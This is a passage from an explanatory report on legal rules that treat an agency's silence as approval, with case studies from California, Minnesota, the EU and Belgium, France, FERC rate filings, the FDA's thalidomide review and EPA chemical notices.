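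The city has 14 days from then to invite California Native American tribes to consult on the project, and it does so on Thursday 20 May. No tribe asks for a consultation within 60 days, so this stage ends on Monday 19 July. The city then has 30 days to decide, until Wednesday 18 August. *New Laws 2026* points out that any public hearing, including its advance notice, has to fit into those 30 days. If the city hasn't decided by the 18th, the developer has its approval on the 19th.

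The "30-day" deadline in this example falls 170 days after filing. If a tribe had asked to consult, the notice, response and consultation could have taken up to 148 days from completeness, and the deadline would have moved to early November. The developer can work out each of these dates in advance, but could not have known when the decision clock would start if the building had needed an environmental impact report.

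### The neighbours' right to be heard

In August 1975, a landowner asked Ventura County to let him divide his property into four lots. The county's planners approved the division without notifying the neighbours. Merlin Horn, who bought the land next door that December, learned of the division by chance. He complained that its design would interfere with his land's only access to public streets, but the county refused to hold a hearing.

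In *Horn v. County of Ventura* (1979), the California Supreme Court ruled that Horn had a constitutional right to a hearing on a nearby subdivision if the facts were as he alleged. Because a county that approves a subdivision applies general standards to one plot and has to weigh conflicting interests, neighbours who stand to lose something substantial are entitled to notice and a chance to be heard before the decision. Posting documents in county buildings was not enough, because the county could not expect people to "haunt" its offices in case a proposal turned up.

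The defendants reasonably countered that the legislature couldn't have meant every approval to follow a hearing, because California's subdivision law already provided for automatic approval if a local government missed its deadline. The court replied that the right to a hearing came from the constitution, which overrides a statute. But it said neighbours can't claim a hearing if the effect on their land is trivial, or if officials only apply objective standards and have no discretion.

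The Permit Streamlining Act originally allowed deemed approval without notice, and the conflict with *Horn* soon reached the courts. Howard Palmer applied to develop 31 acres in Ojai in December 1980. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the city stamped his application "Accepted" and did nothing more until February 1983, when it held a hearing and rejected the project. Ojai argued that deemed approval would be unconstitutional because the neighbours had received no notice. In 1986 an appeal court ruled that a city could not avoid deemed approval by relying on its own failure to notify people.

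That answer dealt with the city's conduct but did not protect the neighbours. In 1987 the legislature amended the Act so that a project counted as approved only if "the public notice required by law" had occurred. Two years later, in a case about an older application, a court held that the original Act was unconstitutional insofar as it approved projects without giving affected landowners notice and a hearing. The California Court of Appeal recounted this history in *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006).

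If the agency didn't give the notice, the applicant could. Under the pre-2025 text, which Sierra County reproduces, the applicant had to warn the agency seven days ahead and then tell the neighbours that the project would count as approved unless the agency acted within 60 days. This gave neighbours time to object, and the explicit warning meant that a city could hardly lose its power to refuse through an oversight.

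Thomas Mahon, who wanted to build two houses in Montara, relied on notices that the county itself had mailed to neighbours and posted on the site. He lost in 2006, seven years after he applied, because the court held that the notices had to say that silence would mean approval, and they didn't. In 2021 a different panel of the California Court of Appeal disagreed in *Linovitz Capo Shores LLC v. California Coastal Commission*. Owners of beachfront mobile homes faced the possible demolition of second storeys that they had already built. The court held that they had received their permits because the Coastal Commission failed to act on their applications. According to Shiigi's *Public Notice Need Not State Permit Will Be Deemed Approved*, an ordinary hearing notice was sufficient.

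Assembly Bill 130 then removed the notice condition, so a project now counts as approved on the day after the deadline even if the neighbours were never notified. The agency must still give notice and hold hearings where other laws require them, but failing to do so no longer prevents deemed approval. This brings back the problem that the 1987 amendment was meant to solve. The legislature cannot repeal the constitutional right in *Horn*, so a neighbour who never received notice can still ask a court to set the permit aside. A careful developer will therefore want the city to give proper notice, and may find it worthwhile to sue under the Act to compel notice or a hearing.

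The argument against the change is much weaker for housing that officials must judge by fixed standards. Assembly Bill 130 brought such housing under the Act with a 60-day limit, and *Horn* expressly excluded decisions based on fixed standards.

A recent dispute in Santa Barbara tested the neighbours' rights under the old text. The owner of a house on Ferrelo Road wanted to replace it with a larger one, and the couple next door appealed. The city's planning commission heard the appeal in December 2024 and planned to continue the hearing on 16 January. On 10 January the owner's lawyer wrote to the city. Three days later the City Attorney replied that the city had missed the Act's deadlines and had held nine hearings, four more than state law allows for a housing project. She cancelled the remaining hearing and accepted the plans under appeal.

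The neighbours sued, and a Santa Barbara Superior Court judge proposed to reject their case in a *Tentative Ruling* (2025), which does not bind other courts, for two reasons. The first was that deemed approval happens automatically, without any official exercising discretion, so the right to a hearing doesn't apply to it. The second was that the neighbours had already received whatever hearing they were due, since they had submitted comments, attended hearings and filed three appeals. The second reason seems sound on these facts. The first is hard to reconcile with *Horn*, where the court considered automatic approval and held that neighbours kept their rights anyway.

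On parts of the coast, neighbours can also appeal a local permit to the Coastal Commission. Huckelbridge reminded planning directors that a city has seven days to notify the commission once it determines that a project is approved by default. The Act's deadlines don't apply to the commission's handling of the appeal, so the developer may have a deemed approval and still be unable to build.

### How often developers use it

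Lawyers who work with the Act describe deemed approval as rare. Bronowski called the statute "seldom-used" in 1991. *Reducing Red Tape*, published by the law firm Cox Castle after the 2025 changes, says the old procedure for applicants to give notice was "uncertain and cumbersome, and thus rarely used". These are impressions rather than counts of applications, but they come from practitioners whose clients would have benefited from deemed approval.

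The court cases suggest why a developer might hesitate. Palmer waited more than five years from his application to the appeal court's ruling. Mahon spent two years in court and gained nothing. Even the owner on Ferrelo Road faced a lawsuit over his permit within a month, although the city had agreed with him within one working day. A lender has good reason to withhold construction money while a court might still cancel the permit, and a long case could easily cost a developer more than the original delay.

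The developer also has to keep dealing with the city. Approval under the Act gives only planning permission. Assembly Bill 130 excludes later permits, such as building permits, from the Act's definition of a development project, so a developer who gets planning approval by default must still apply to the same city for them. The developer may be better off giving the city a few more weeks than threatening legal action.

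The rule can still affect cities' decisions even though deemed approvals are rare. If a city hurries to decide on day 59 because of the default, or gives a developer an answer after a quiet reminder from a lawyer, there is no deemed approval to count. Researchers could look for these effects by checking whether decisions bunch just before the deadline, and whether they do so only in projects whose clock has started. Comparing permit times before and after June 2025 would not isolate the default's effect, because Assembly Bill 130 dropped the notice condition and exempted much housing from environmental study on the same day.

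The 2025 law strengthened deemed approval for housing that no longer needs an environmental study. The clock starts without the city's cooperation, and the developer doesn't have to warn anyone before claiming the permit. Developers of projects that still need an environmental impact report gain less. They don't have to give notice either, but the city still decides when the report is finished.

Later bills have mostly concerned the deadlines. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1007* (2025), approved that October, cut the time *responsible agencies* have to decide on certain affordable housing and mixed-use developments from 90 days to 45, according to Burke, Williams & Sorensen's *Public Law Update*. Responsible agencies are the other public bodies whose permission a project needs. Another 2025 bill proposed deemed approval for permits needed after planning permission if a state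 department missed its deadline. A 2026 bill to amend the Act's time limits again passed its first committee 8–0 in April, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1997* (2026).

### Minnesota's 60 days

Minnesota's rule is much shorter. An agency that doesn't deny a request within 60 days has approved it, according to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Time Deadline for Agency Action* (2025). The rule covers written requests about zoning, septic systems and a few other land and water matters. It doesn't cover building permits or subdivision review, as Griffin (2022) notes in *"60-Day Rule" Deadline for Certain Agency Actions*, a brief for the state House of Representatives.

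The clock starts when the agency receives a complete request. If something is missing, the agency can restart the 60 days only by saying so in writing within 15 business days. In the apartment example, the city's letter of 24 March about the parking plan met California's deadline, but in Minnesota it would have been two business days late, so the 60 days would still have run from 1 March and ended on Friday 30 April.

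The city could still have given itself more time. An agency may add up to 60 days if, before the first 60 end, it writes to the applicant with its reasons and the expected length of the extension. Unlike a Californian city, it doesn't need the applicant's consent. In *American Tower v. City of Grant* (2001), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that needing more time is a sufficient reason, even without extenuating circumstances. A city that sends the letter in time can therefore have up to 120 days, which in the example would have lasted until 29 June. Because extensions are so easy to get, Minnesota's default mainly affects cities that lose track of an application.

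Environmental review can delay the decision here too. If another law requires a process before the agency can decide, and that process makes the 60-day limit impossible to meet, the agency gets 60 days after the process ends. Griffin cites a case in which a citizens' petition had started the environmental review, so opponents as well as officials can sometimes postpone the deadline.

In Minnesota, only a denial stops an application from being approved by default, so the courts and legislature have had to define denial. Under the statute, a failed motion to approve counts as a denial if the members who voted against it state their reasons on the record. Without this rule, if a six-member council split three to three on a motion to approve and nobody moved to deny, the application might be approved by default even though half the council opposed it.

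The agency must also give the applicant a written statement of its reasons within the time limit. In *Hans Hagen Homes v. City of Minnetrista* (2007), the city refused an application in time and stated its reasons at the meeting, but failed to provide the written copy. The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that the developer was not entitled to automatic approval. It held that breaking a mandatory requirement, such as the duty to decide in time, triggers approval, but breaking a directory one, such as the duty to provide written reasons, does not. The court followed the same reasoning in *Johnson v. Cook County* (2010).

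These rulings protect the public from permits created by clerical mistakes, but they also make it easy for a council that hasn't finished its review to avoid automatic approval by issuing a last-minute refusal. If the refusal came from a failed motion to approve, the applicant may resubmit the same request immediately.

When a Minnesota agency misses its deadline, the request is approved only if the agency had the power to approve it. Griffin cites *Breza v. City of Minnetrista* (2006) for this limit, which resembles the Californian ruling about projects that conflict with zoning. An applicant who relies on the default still needs to check that the project is legal, because the missed deadline makes up only for the lack of a decision.

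Minnesota is more cautious with licences from state agencies. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Time Limitation*, a licence also counts as granted after 60 days, unless the application needs a public hearing or an environmental assessment. This exclusion avoids the conflict with neighbours' rights that California has spent decades trying to resolve. An agency can also decide that it needs longer than 60 days, and no court may review that decision. Even after a licence is granted by default, the agency may suspend, limit or revoke it if the holder breaks the applicable rules.

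## Where does the law refuse to let silence count as approval?

Minnesota doesn't let state agencies grant a licence by silence if the application needs an environmental assessment. The European Union's highest court imposed a similar limit on Belgium, although EU law makes silence count as approval for many ordinary businesses. The problem was different in a US dispute over electricity prices, where a large increase took effect because the regulator's members were evenly split, and opponents had no decision to challenge.

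### The European rule for service businesses

The EU adopted the Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), to make it easier for firms to set up and trade in other member states. If a firm needs an authorisation before it can start, the authority has a set period to answer, which begins once it has a complete file. The authority can extend the period once if the case is complex, but before the first period ends it must tell the applicant why and for how long. If it still misses the deadline, Article 13(4) treats the authorisation as granted.

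A member state can depart from deemed approval if it has "overriding reasons relating to the public interest", which include the legitimate interests of third parties. The directive's preamble lists public health, consumer protection, animal health and the urban environment among these reasons. One alternative it suggests is to treat silence as a refusal that can be challenged in court.

The directive covers businesses such as architects, estate agents, car rental firms and management consultants. It excludes financial services, healthcare, transport and gambling, and it doesn't apply to planning rules or building standards. Lawmakers had various reasons for these exclusions, but as a result the default never applies to many of the activities in which a mistaken approval could do the most damage.

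Even for the businesses it covers, the default fits awkwardly with the directive's limit on requiring authorisation in advance. A state may require it only if a later inspection would come too late to detect defects in the service. Under such a scheme, an applicant approved by silence has skipped the only check that works. The preamble preserves a state's power to withdraw an authorisation whose conditions "are no longer fulfilled", but that wording doesn't obviously cover an applicant who never met them. States therefore need the public-interest exception for any permit that guards against serious harm.

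### Belgium's environmental permits

Five years before the directive, the Court of Justice had ruled on a system of tacit approval for environmental permits in Flanders and Wallonia. If the first authority didn't answer a firm's application, the law treated the application as refused. It could then go to a second-level authority, and if that authority also missed its deadline, the firm had its permit. A plant could therefore start operating without anyone having examined its application.

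The European Commission took Belgium to court over five EU directives. Four of them, on waste, dangerous substances in water, groundwater and air pollution from industrial plants, required the activities they covered to have state authorisation in advance. The fifth required an assessment of a project's environmental effects before the authorities consented to it.

The Flemish government had argued in letters to the Commission that tacit permits were few and limited in scope, and that officials examined every request thoroughly because they knew what would happen if they missed the deadline. By the time the case reached the Court, Belgium no longer disputed the breach and said only that new legislation was on its way.

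In *Commission v Belgium* (2001), the European Court of Justice held that tacit authorisation was incompatible with all five directives at issue, because each requires national authorities "to examine individually every request for authorisation". The Court relied on its earlier rulings that the groundwater directive requires an express decision after each investigation and that the essential aim of the environmental assessment directive is to have a project's effects assessed before consent is given.

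The Flemish claim about thorough examinations may well have been true, but the Court didn't need to test it, because the Flemish rules would have given a firm its permit whether or not anybody had read the file. EU directives require a state to achieve a result, and a state whose law allows unexamined permits has not guaranteed that result, even if its officials are conscientious. A government that defends deemed approval as rare has the same problem wherever the law requires an examination.

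It is less clear that a duty to examine a request implies a duty to answer it expressly. An authority could assess the plant carefully, decide that it was safe and then post its decision a day late. The Court's conclusion rules out that tacit permit too, even though the authority would have examined the request individually. For groundwater, the Court could rely on its earlier ruling that the decision must be express. It gave little explanation for the other directives, perhaps because Belgium wasn't contesting the point.

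The ruling also leaves considerable room for deadlines. It interprets five particular directives, so it doesn't ban tacit approval throughout EU law, as the Services Directive later confirmed. It also concerns only the permit itself. To speed up the intermediate steps, a legislature could apparently still provide that an application counts as complete if the authority doesn't object within 30 days, or that a consulted body is taken to have no comments if it doesn't reply, as long as an official examines the project and issues the final decision.

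It is less clear whether silence may count as refusal. The Court mentions only tacit authorisation in its conclusion, but a request that fails because nobody answered has not been individually examined either. A tacit refusal at least keeps the plant closed while the applicant appeals, so it doesn't expose the public to the risk that the directives address.

Belgium was slow to change its law. In July 2003, two years after the judgment, the Commission formally warned it for failing to comply (Agence Europe, *Commission sends Belgium reasoned opinion for non-respect of Court ruling*, 2003). Margot Wallström, the Environment Commissioner, said people were entitled to expect "proper and express consideration" of activities that might affect them (*Procedure tegen België wegens niet-naleving EU-richtlijnen milieubescherming*).

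### France's 2,400 exceptions

France tried to make deemed approval the general rule across its administration. Since 1864, silence from a French authority had normally meant refusal. A law of 12 November 2013 reversed this default, making two months of silence mean acceptance. The government added the change by amendment while parliament was debating the bill, and then had to work out which procedures could safely follow the new rule.

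Two senators, Portelli and Sueur (2015), reviewed the results in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*. They found that silence still meant refusal in two-thirds of the about 3,600 procedures the state had to classify.

| Result of silence | Procedures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after two months | 730 | Postponing attendance at the national defence and citizenship day |
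| Approval after a longer period | 470 | Renewing the approval of a site that handles scrapped vehicles |
| Refusal, on grounds set out in the statute | 1,800 | Approving a gunsmith |
| Refusal, under an exception the government chose to make | 600 | Registering a boat |

Silence had already meant approval in about 400 procedures before the reform, including most building permits, so the new rule added about 800.

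The 1,800 statutory exceptions cover cases in which tacit approval would be incompatible with France's international and European commitments, national security, public order, or constitutional freedoms and principles. The exception for European commitments gives effect to rulings such as the one against Belgium. The constitutional exception comes from a 1995 ruling by France's Constitutional Council that some decisions pose too great a risk to individual liberty to be made by silence. The senators also gave the example of refugee status, which it seemed inconceivable to grant just because an office had failed to act.

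The other 600 exceptions have a looser basis. The government could make them because of the purpose of a decision or for reasons of "good administration", a phrase that Portelli told his colleagues was vague. Some are probably sensible, such as the one for disabled students who request adjustments to their courses. Silence can't grant such a request, because somebody has to decide what the adjustments will be and then make them. A committee of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, explained in 2024 that the rule only works for requests an authority can answer with yes or no. It is less clear why boat registration needs an exception.

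The agriculture ministry gave a more detailed breakdown in its January 2015 answer to a parliamentary question, Lionel Tardy's *Question écrite n° 69497*. It had moved 110 procedures to approval by silence and kept 98 in which silence meant refusal. For 28 of those 98, approval by silence would have conflicted with a higher norm such as a treaty or the constitution, and for 32, with a special law or a directly applicable EU regulation. The remaining 38 were the government's own choice. The decrees that list the exceptions omit the 32, because the general rule did not apply to them.

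The result was hard for the public to follow. Portelli and Sueur gave the example of a parent dealing with the education system. Silence means yes after two months if the parent asks to move a child to another school partway through a stage of schooling, and after three months if the request is for a school outside the local catchment area. Silence means no after two months on an application to the preparatory classes for France's elite colleges, and after eight months on a request for university housing. To find out whether a procedure was an exception, a person had to search 42 decrees.

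The senators believed the reform was also making officials answer faster, because officials had to avoid approving unsuitable requests by accident. This is plausible but unproven, since the senators gave no figures for waiting times. In December 2015, the government promised in its reply to Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier's *Question écrite n° 88473* to reconsider the exceptions and reduce their number.

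In 2024 the Senate committee still thought the rule applied too narrowly. It also found that some authorities were avoiding the rule by asking for extra documents, which reset the clock. The committee proposed that such requests only pause the clock.

The committee was also concerned about people who might object to an approval. If an office loses a request, the applicant acquires a right that nobody meant to grant. Neighbours or competitors have no way of learning about an implicit decision, so they can lose their chance to appeal. The committee proposed that authorities publish a request within 15 days if silence could grant it and an express approval would have required publicity. Third parties would then hear about the request in time to object. They still wouldn't learn why the authority had allowed it, since a tacit approval comes without reasons.

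### The New England capacity auction

Under US electricity law, a rate change can be approved without a decision by the regulator. Section 205 of the Federal Power Act requires companies to charge "just and reasonable" rates for wholesale electricity. To change a rate, a company files with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), normally giving 60 days' notice. FERC can hold a hearing on the new rate and suspend it for up to five months in the meantime. If FERC does nothing, the rate takes effect when the notice period ends.

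In February 2014, ISO New England, the private nonprofit that runs the region's electricity markets, held an auction for generating capacity, in which power suppliers compete to be paid for being available three years later. The price falls in stages and suppliers drop out until those remaining can provide just enough capacity. Too few suppliers competed for the auction to work normally, so administrative pricing rules applied. The region's cost for a year's capacity rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion.

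The consumer group Public Citizen and the state of Connecticut objected, arguing that the prices resulted from an exercise of market power. FERC asked ISO New England for more information in June and received it on 17 July. One of FERC's five seats was vacant at the time, as Public Citizen recounts on its page about the case. Two of the four commissioners wanted to examine whether the prices were reasonable, and the other two, including the chairperson, would have approved them. The chairperson argued that FERC had no authority to examine the result if ISO New England had followed auction rules that FERC had already approved.

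On 16 September, 61 days after ISO New England's reply, FERC's secretary issued a notice that the new prices had taken effect by operation of law. When the objectors asked FERC to reconsider, the secretary replied that there was no order to reconsider. A tied vote had the same practical effect as a vote to approve but, unlike an approval, could not be challenged in court.

The objectors sued anyway and lost in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reasoned that the Federal Power Act allows people to challenge an order FERC issues, and that FERC acts only by majority vote. A two-to-two vote is not a majority, so FERC had not acted, and the secretary's notice only described the result of the tie.

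The court then considered whether it could review FERC's failure to act. Under general administrative law, courts can review inaction only if the agency failed to take a specific step the law required. Under Section 205, FERC "may" suspend a rate and has authority to hold a hearing, so both steps are discretionary. The statute also declares unreasonable rates unlawful, but the judges read this as a general aim, not a command to reject every such rate.

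FERC relied on an earlier case, *Sprint Nextel v. FCC* (2007), in which a company had asked the FCC to stop applying certain rules, the FCC deadlocked, and the statute deemed the request granted. The court held that "Congress, not the Commission" granted it, so there was no agency decision to review. The objectors relied on *Amador County v. Salazar* (2011), which concerned gambling agreements that need the Secretary of the Interior's approval. If the Secretary doesn't act within 45 days, the agreement counts as approved, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the gambling statute. The court held that these words require the Secretary to reject an agreement that breaks the statute, so courts can review a failure to do so. Section 205 has no such words, and the judges followed *Sprint Nextel*.

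The judges were uneasy about the result. They called the chairperson's view of FERC's authority "questionable at best", but said they had no power to assess it. Under a settlement FERC approved in 2006, parties could challenge auction prices and FERC was supposed to address their challenges, but the tie prevented it from doing so. The court said that any unfairness came from the statute and that only Congress could correct it.

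Section 206 of the Act lets people challenge a rate already in effect. But a complaint goes to the same commission, and the commissioners who thought they had no authority over the auction result might well have taken the same view of the complaint.

### Reviewing a tied vote

In 2018, Congress added section 205(g), which gives people an express right to judicial review when a rate takes effect without an order. The D.C. Circuit (2023) described the amendment as a response to the 2016 decision. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, it applies when FERC fails to decide because its members are deadlocked or too few to act.

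The first ruling under the amendment concerned PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM wanted to narrow a rule that set a minimum price for some bids in its capacity auctions. FERC's commissioners split two against two, and the narrower rule took effect in September 2021. The utility regulators of Pennsylvania and Ohio, along with two associations of power generators, wanted to overturn it.

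The Act required them to ask FERC to reconsider before going to court. FERC didn't answer those requests either, so they counted as denied on 29 November 2021, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Third Circuit Upholds FERC's Approval of PJM's Focused MOPR* (2023). PJM's rule had taken effect because FERC issued no order, and FERC's failure to answer the objections then allowed the challengers to go to court.

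The case went to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, which used its power to review such "action by inaction" for the first time. In December 2023 it held that the outcome was a final agency action it could review, but rejected all three petitions, as the law firm Bracewell (2023) explains.

The court also chose to review PJM's rule under the same standard as an order approved by a majority of commissioners, according to another law firm, Day Pitney (2023). Under that standard, judges ask whether the outcome was arbitrary or capricious and don't substitute their own judgment about the best rule. The court could instead have considered the matter afresh, giving no weight to the views of the commissioners who supported the change.

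When commissioners tie, this favours the company that filed the change, even though Congress gave opponents a hearing in court. PJM didn't have to persuade a majority of commissioners, yet its opponents had to overcome the deference that courts normally give to a majority's decision. A reasonable objection is that judges defer to an agency because it has reached a conclusion, and FERC hadn't reached one. But if courts reviewed these cases afresh, three judges would become the regulators of a complex electricity market whenever FERC had a vacancy and a split vote.

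### Two tests for approval by silence

The cases suggest two tests for any rule that treats silence as approval: whether the law requires someone to assess the application before the activity begins, and whether people affected by the approval can later obtain the reasons for it and have a court examine them.

Belgium's permits failed the assessment test. The FCC's rule for tower modifications passes more easily, because the town only has to check that a request qualifies. In California, approving an apartment building by silence often no longer skips a required study, because a 2025 exemption removed the requirement for buildings that might have needed a study a year earlier. The test can show that a default conflicts with a duty to assess, but not whether the legislature was right to remove that duty.

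Deemed approval is also much safer when the clock starts after the environmental assessment, if the assessment is all the law requires. Where a Californian project still needs an environmental impact report, the clock starts only once the report is finished. A city that misses the deadline can lose its chance to weigh the findings, but the study has been done. This order would not have made the Belgian system lawful, because the Court also required an express decision.

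To test the reasons for a deemed approval, people need to know that the approval exists, have a right to challenge it, and be able to show a court why it happened. In New England, people knew about the price increase, and the commissioners had published statements explaining their votes, but no one had a right to challenge the outcome. Congress created that right in 2018. In France, third parties may have a right to appeal but never learn of the approval.

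An approval that results from overwork is harder to review than one that results from a tied vote. Deadlocked commissioners have usually studied the filing and can explain their positions. If an office lets an application through because nobody had time to open it, the office has no reasons to give, and a legislature can't create them by granting a right to sue. A court would have only the applicant's papers to examine. The condition in the gambling statute partly solves this problem because a judge can compare an agreement with the law without knowing why the Secretary stayed silent. That works if the law sets a definite standard, but much less well if the regulator was supposed to use expert judgment about a risk, because the judge would then have to make the assessment that the regulator never made.

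## What happened when new drugs and chemicals were cleared by default?

The United States cleared new medicines by default for 24 years. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA didn't act within 60 days, the application took effect and the company could start selling the drug. The FDA could extend this deadline to at most 180 days after filing.

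### How Frances Kelsey kept restarting the clock

In 1957 the West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling a sedative called thalidomide. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. On 12 September 1960 its American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. Merrell enclosed very favorable reports from Europe, and the FDA treated the application as routine, according to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018). The file went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes her recalling that her supervisors expected sleeping pills to be "a very easy one".

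Kelsey thought the evidence was poor. She wanted clinical data, but Merrell had relied on testimonials, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. She didn't have to prove within 60 days that the drug was dangerous, because the FDA treated an application as withdrawn if a reviewer told the company it was incomplete. The company then had to resubmit it with more data, which started a new 60 days.

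Her first letter to Merrell therefore neither approved nor rejected Kevadon. A few days after she sent it, Merrell's F. Joseph Murray called to ask what was happening, because the letter hadn't arrived. Murray was friendly with other FDA staff, and Warsh explains in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* that applications at the time generally just passed. Murray followed up with more calls, letters and visits. Kelsey kept asking for evidence, and the clock restarted several times, as the FDA historian John Swann told WTOP in *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

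In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed signs of nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell about it, and in May asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, German doctors linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborns, and Grünenthal took it off the German market. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962, 18 months after filing it.

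### Whether thalidomide is a case against default approval

The default never released thalidomide, although the drug is an obvious example against approval by silence. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes Kelsey as refusing to approve it. Strictly, she didn't need to refuse it, because she could keep sending the application back while the evidence was inadequate.

The outcome depended on a reviewer using that power in time. If Kelsey had not acted on the file for two months, Merrell could have started selling Kevadon in November 1960, a year before doctors publicly linked the drug to birth defects. Requiring affirmative approval would have kept the drug off the market if she had missed the deadline, but not if a reviewer had believed the testimonials and approved it.

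The extra time also helped because people in other countries were already taking thalidomide. Kelsey had good reasons to distrust the application in 1960, but she didn't know then that the drug caused birth defects. She learned about the nerve damage from a British doctor, and the evidence of birth defects also came from abroad. If the United States had been the first country to consider thalidomide, she might have spent a year sending incompleteness letters without receiving any warning of these harms.

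Several modern shot clocks would have stopped Kelsey from asking about nerve damage when she did, because the FCC and California both limit what officials can ask for after the first few weeks. She couldn't have asked in her first letter, because the *British Medical Journal* didn't publish the warning until 31 December 1960. The limits stop officials from inventing new questions, which is reasonable for an antenna because the drawings contain nearly everything the town needs to know. But when important evidence may appear after filing, such limits also stop officials from asking about new dangers.

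### Why Congress required approval in 1962

The American public learned about thalidomide in July 1962, while Congress was considering a drug bill that had begun mainly as an attempt to control prices. According to Global Health NOW, the drug had harmed thousands of babies abroad, which drew Congress's attention to how companies tested medicines. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

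The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and prohibited them from selling it until the FDA approved it. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing on why it should not. If the FDA took longer, the drug stayed off the market. Later laws added user fees and target dates to make the agency faster, but Congress kept the approval requirement.

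Affirmative approval suited the new standard better. Reviewers now had to judge whether clinical trials showed a benefit, and 60 days passing without a decision is not evidence of one. It also let reviewers be more candid. Under the 1938 Act, a reviewer who was still unsure whether a drug was safe had to find something missing from the application before the deadline. After 1962, the reviewer could keep working until satisfied. The disadvantage is that patients may wait longer for a good drug and have no automatic remedy if the FDA is slow.

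Thalidomide did reach Americans through another gap in the 1938 Act, which let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with very little supervision. Merrell distributed more than two million thalidomide tablets to over a thousand doctors while Kelsey was holding up its application. Some of the patients who took them were pregnant, and a small number of American babies had birth defects as a result. The 1962 amendments strengthened the FDA's control over this kind of testing too.

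### The 30-day rule for clinical trials

A default still applies at the earlier stage of human trials. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company generally has to file an investigational new drug application, which describes the drug, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and the plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a *clinical hold*, an order to delay or suspend a trial. Even if the trials succeed, the company can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval.

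Wrongly allowing a drug trial exposes far fewer people than wrongly allowing the drug's sale. The first trials of a drug usually involve between 20 and 80 people. West Germans were taking a million doses of thalidomide a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine. The harm $h$ from wrongly letting an application through, in the earlier sum, is therefore much smaller for a trial, even if the drug is just as dangerous.

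An ethics board also has to approve the trial plan, and participants have to give informed consent. If the drug may have caused an unexpected reaction that kills a participant or threatens their life, the company must report it within seven days of learning about it. The FDA can impose a hold at any point, even after missing the 30-day deadline.

One ground for a hold is that the application contains too little information to assess the risk to participants. Today's reviewers can therefore delay a trial over missing information, much as Kelsey delayed approval with her incompleteness letters, but a hold is more secure. A trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond to the application, but once the FDA imposes a hold, the trial can't start or resume until the agency agrees. The FDA is supposed to answer a company's response to a hold within 30 days, but the hold remains in place if it misses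 that deadline.

These protections are weaker against harm that takes months to appear. An order to stop a trial comes too late for a participant who has already received a damaging dose, and thalidomide's effects on a baby became visible only at birth. The 30-day default is tolerable because companies normally start with a few people under observation. It would be much harder to defend if companies could again send tablets to a thousand doctors as a "trial".

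### New chemicals before 2016

Industrial chemicals also had a waiting period, but it wasn't followed by a clinical trial with small groups and close observation. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA didn't act within that period, the company could begin production.

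The Act didn't generally require the company to test the chemical first. To hold up a chemical for testing, the EPA had to find that the agency lacked information and that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or would reach people or the environment in large quantities. If the manufacturer objected to an order, the EPA had to ask a court for an injunction. Kelsey could send back an application just because it lacked good safety data, but an EPA reviewer also had to find a possible risk or large-scale exposure before the 90 days ran out.

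Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in March 2026 that 80 per cent of new chemicals between 1976 and 2016 entered commerce without a formal safety review (*A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). Sometimes the EPA was reasonably confident that the chemical was safe, and sometimes the 90 days ran out before it could act, so the figure isn't a measure of missed deadlines. The EPA's silence allowed production in both cases, so permission to manufacture a chemical didn't show whether anyone had reached a conclusion about it.

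Environmental groups blame this rule for serious contamination. Earthjustice's *Senate Republicans’ Sledgehammer To Our Nation’s Chemical Safety Law* (2026) claims that default approvals let PFAS, a large family of very persistent industrial chemicals, "flood the country" without review. But some of that contamination came from chemicals that never went through the 90-day review, so a stricter rule on day 90 wouldn't have caught them. Companies were making the best-known PFAS decades before 1976, and the Act let chemicals already on the market stay there without a new-chemical review. Senator Jeff Merkley told the hearing that another 600 PFAS had come through an exemption for chemicals made in low volumes.

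### What changed in 2016

Congress amended TSCA in 2016 and ended the default. The EPA still has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more, but it must now make a finding about each new chemical before production starts. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If it finds that the chemical presents or may present such a risk, or that it lacks the information to judge, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical.

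If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still complete the review. It can keep the fee if it certifies that the company failed to provide required information or unduly delayed the process. A company can ask the EPA to suspend the review, and the suspended days don't count toward the deadline. A company that needs a favourable finding has little reason to refuse if a reviewer suggests a suspension, so the refund may put little pressure on the agency.

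The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA had missed most of its TSCA deadlines since 2016. Of the new-chemical reviews the EPA completed from 2017 through 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10 per cent within 90 days (GAO 2023). There were 1,163 such reviews, the National Law Review reports, and between 53 and 90 per cent took at least 181 days, longer than the 90 days plus the full extension.

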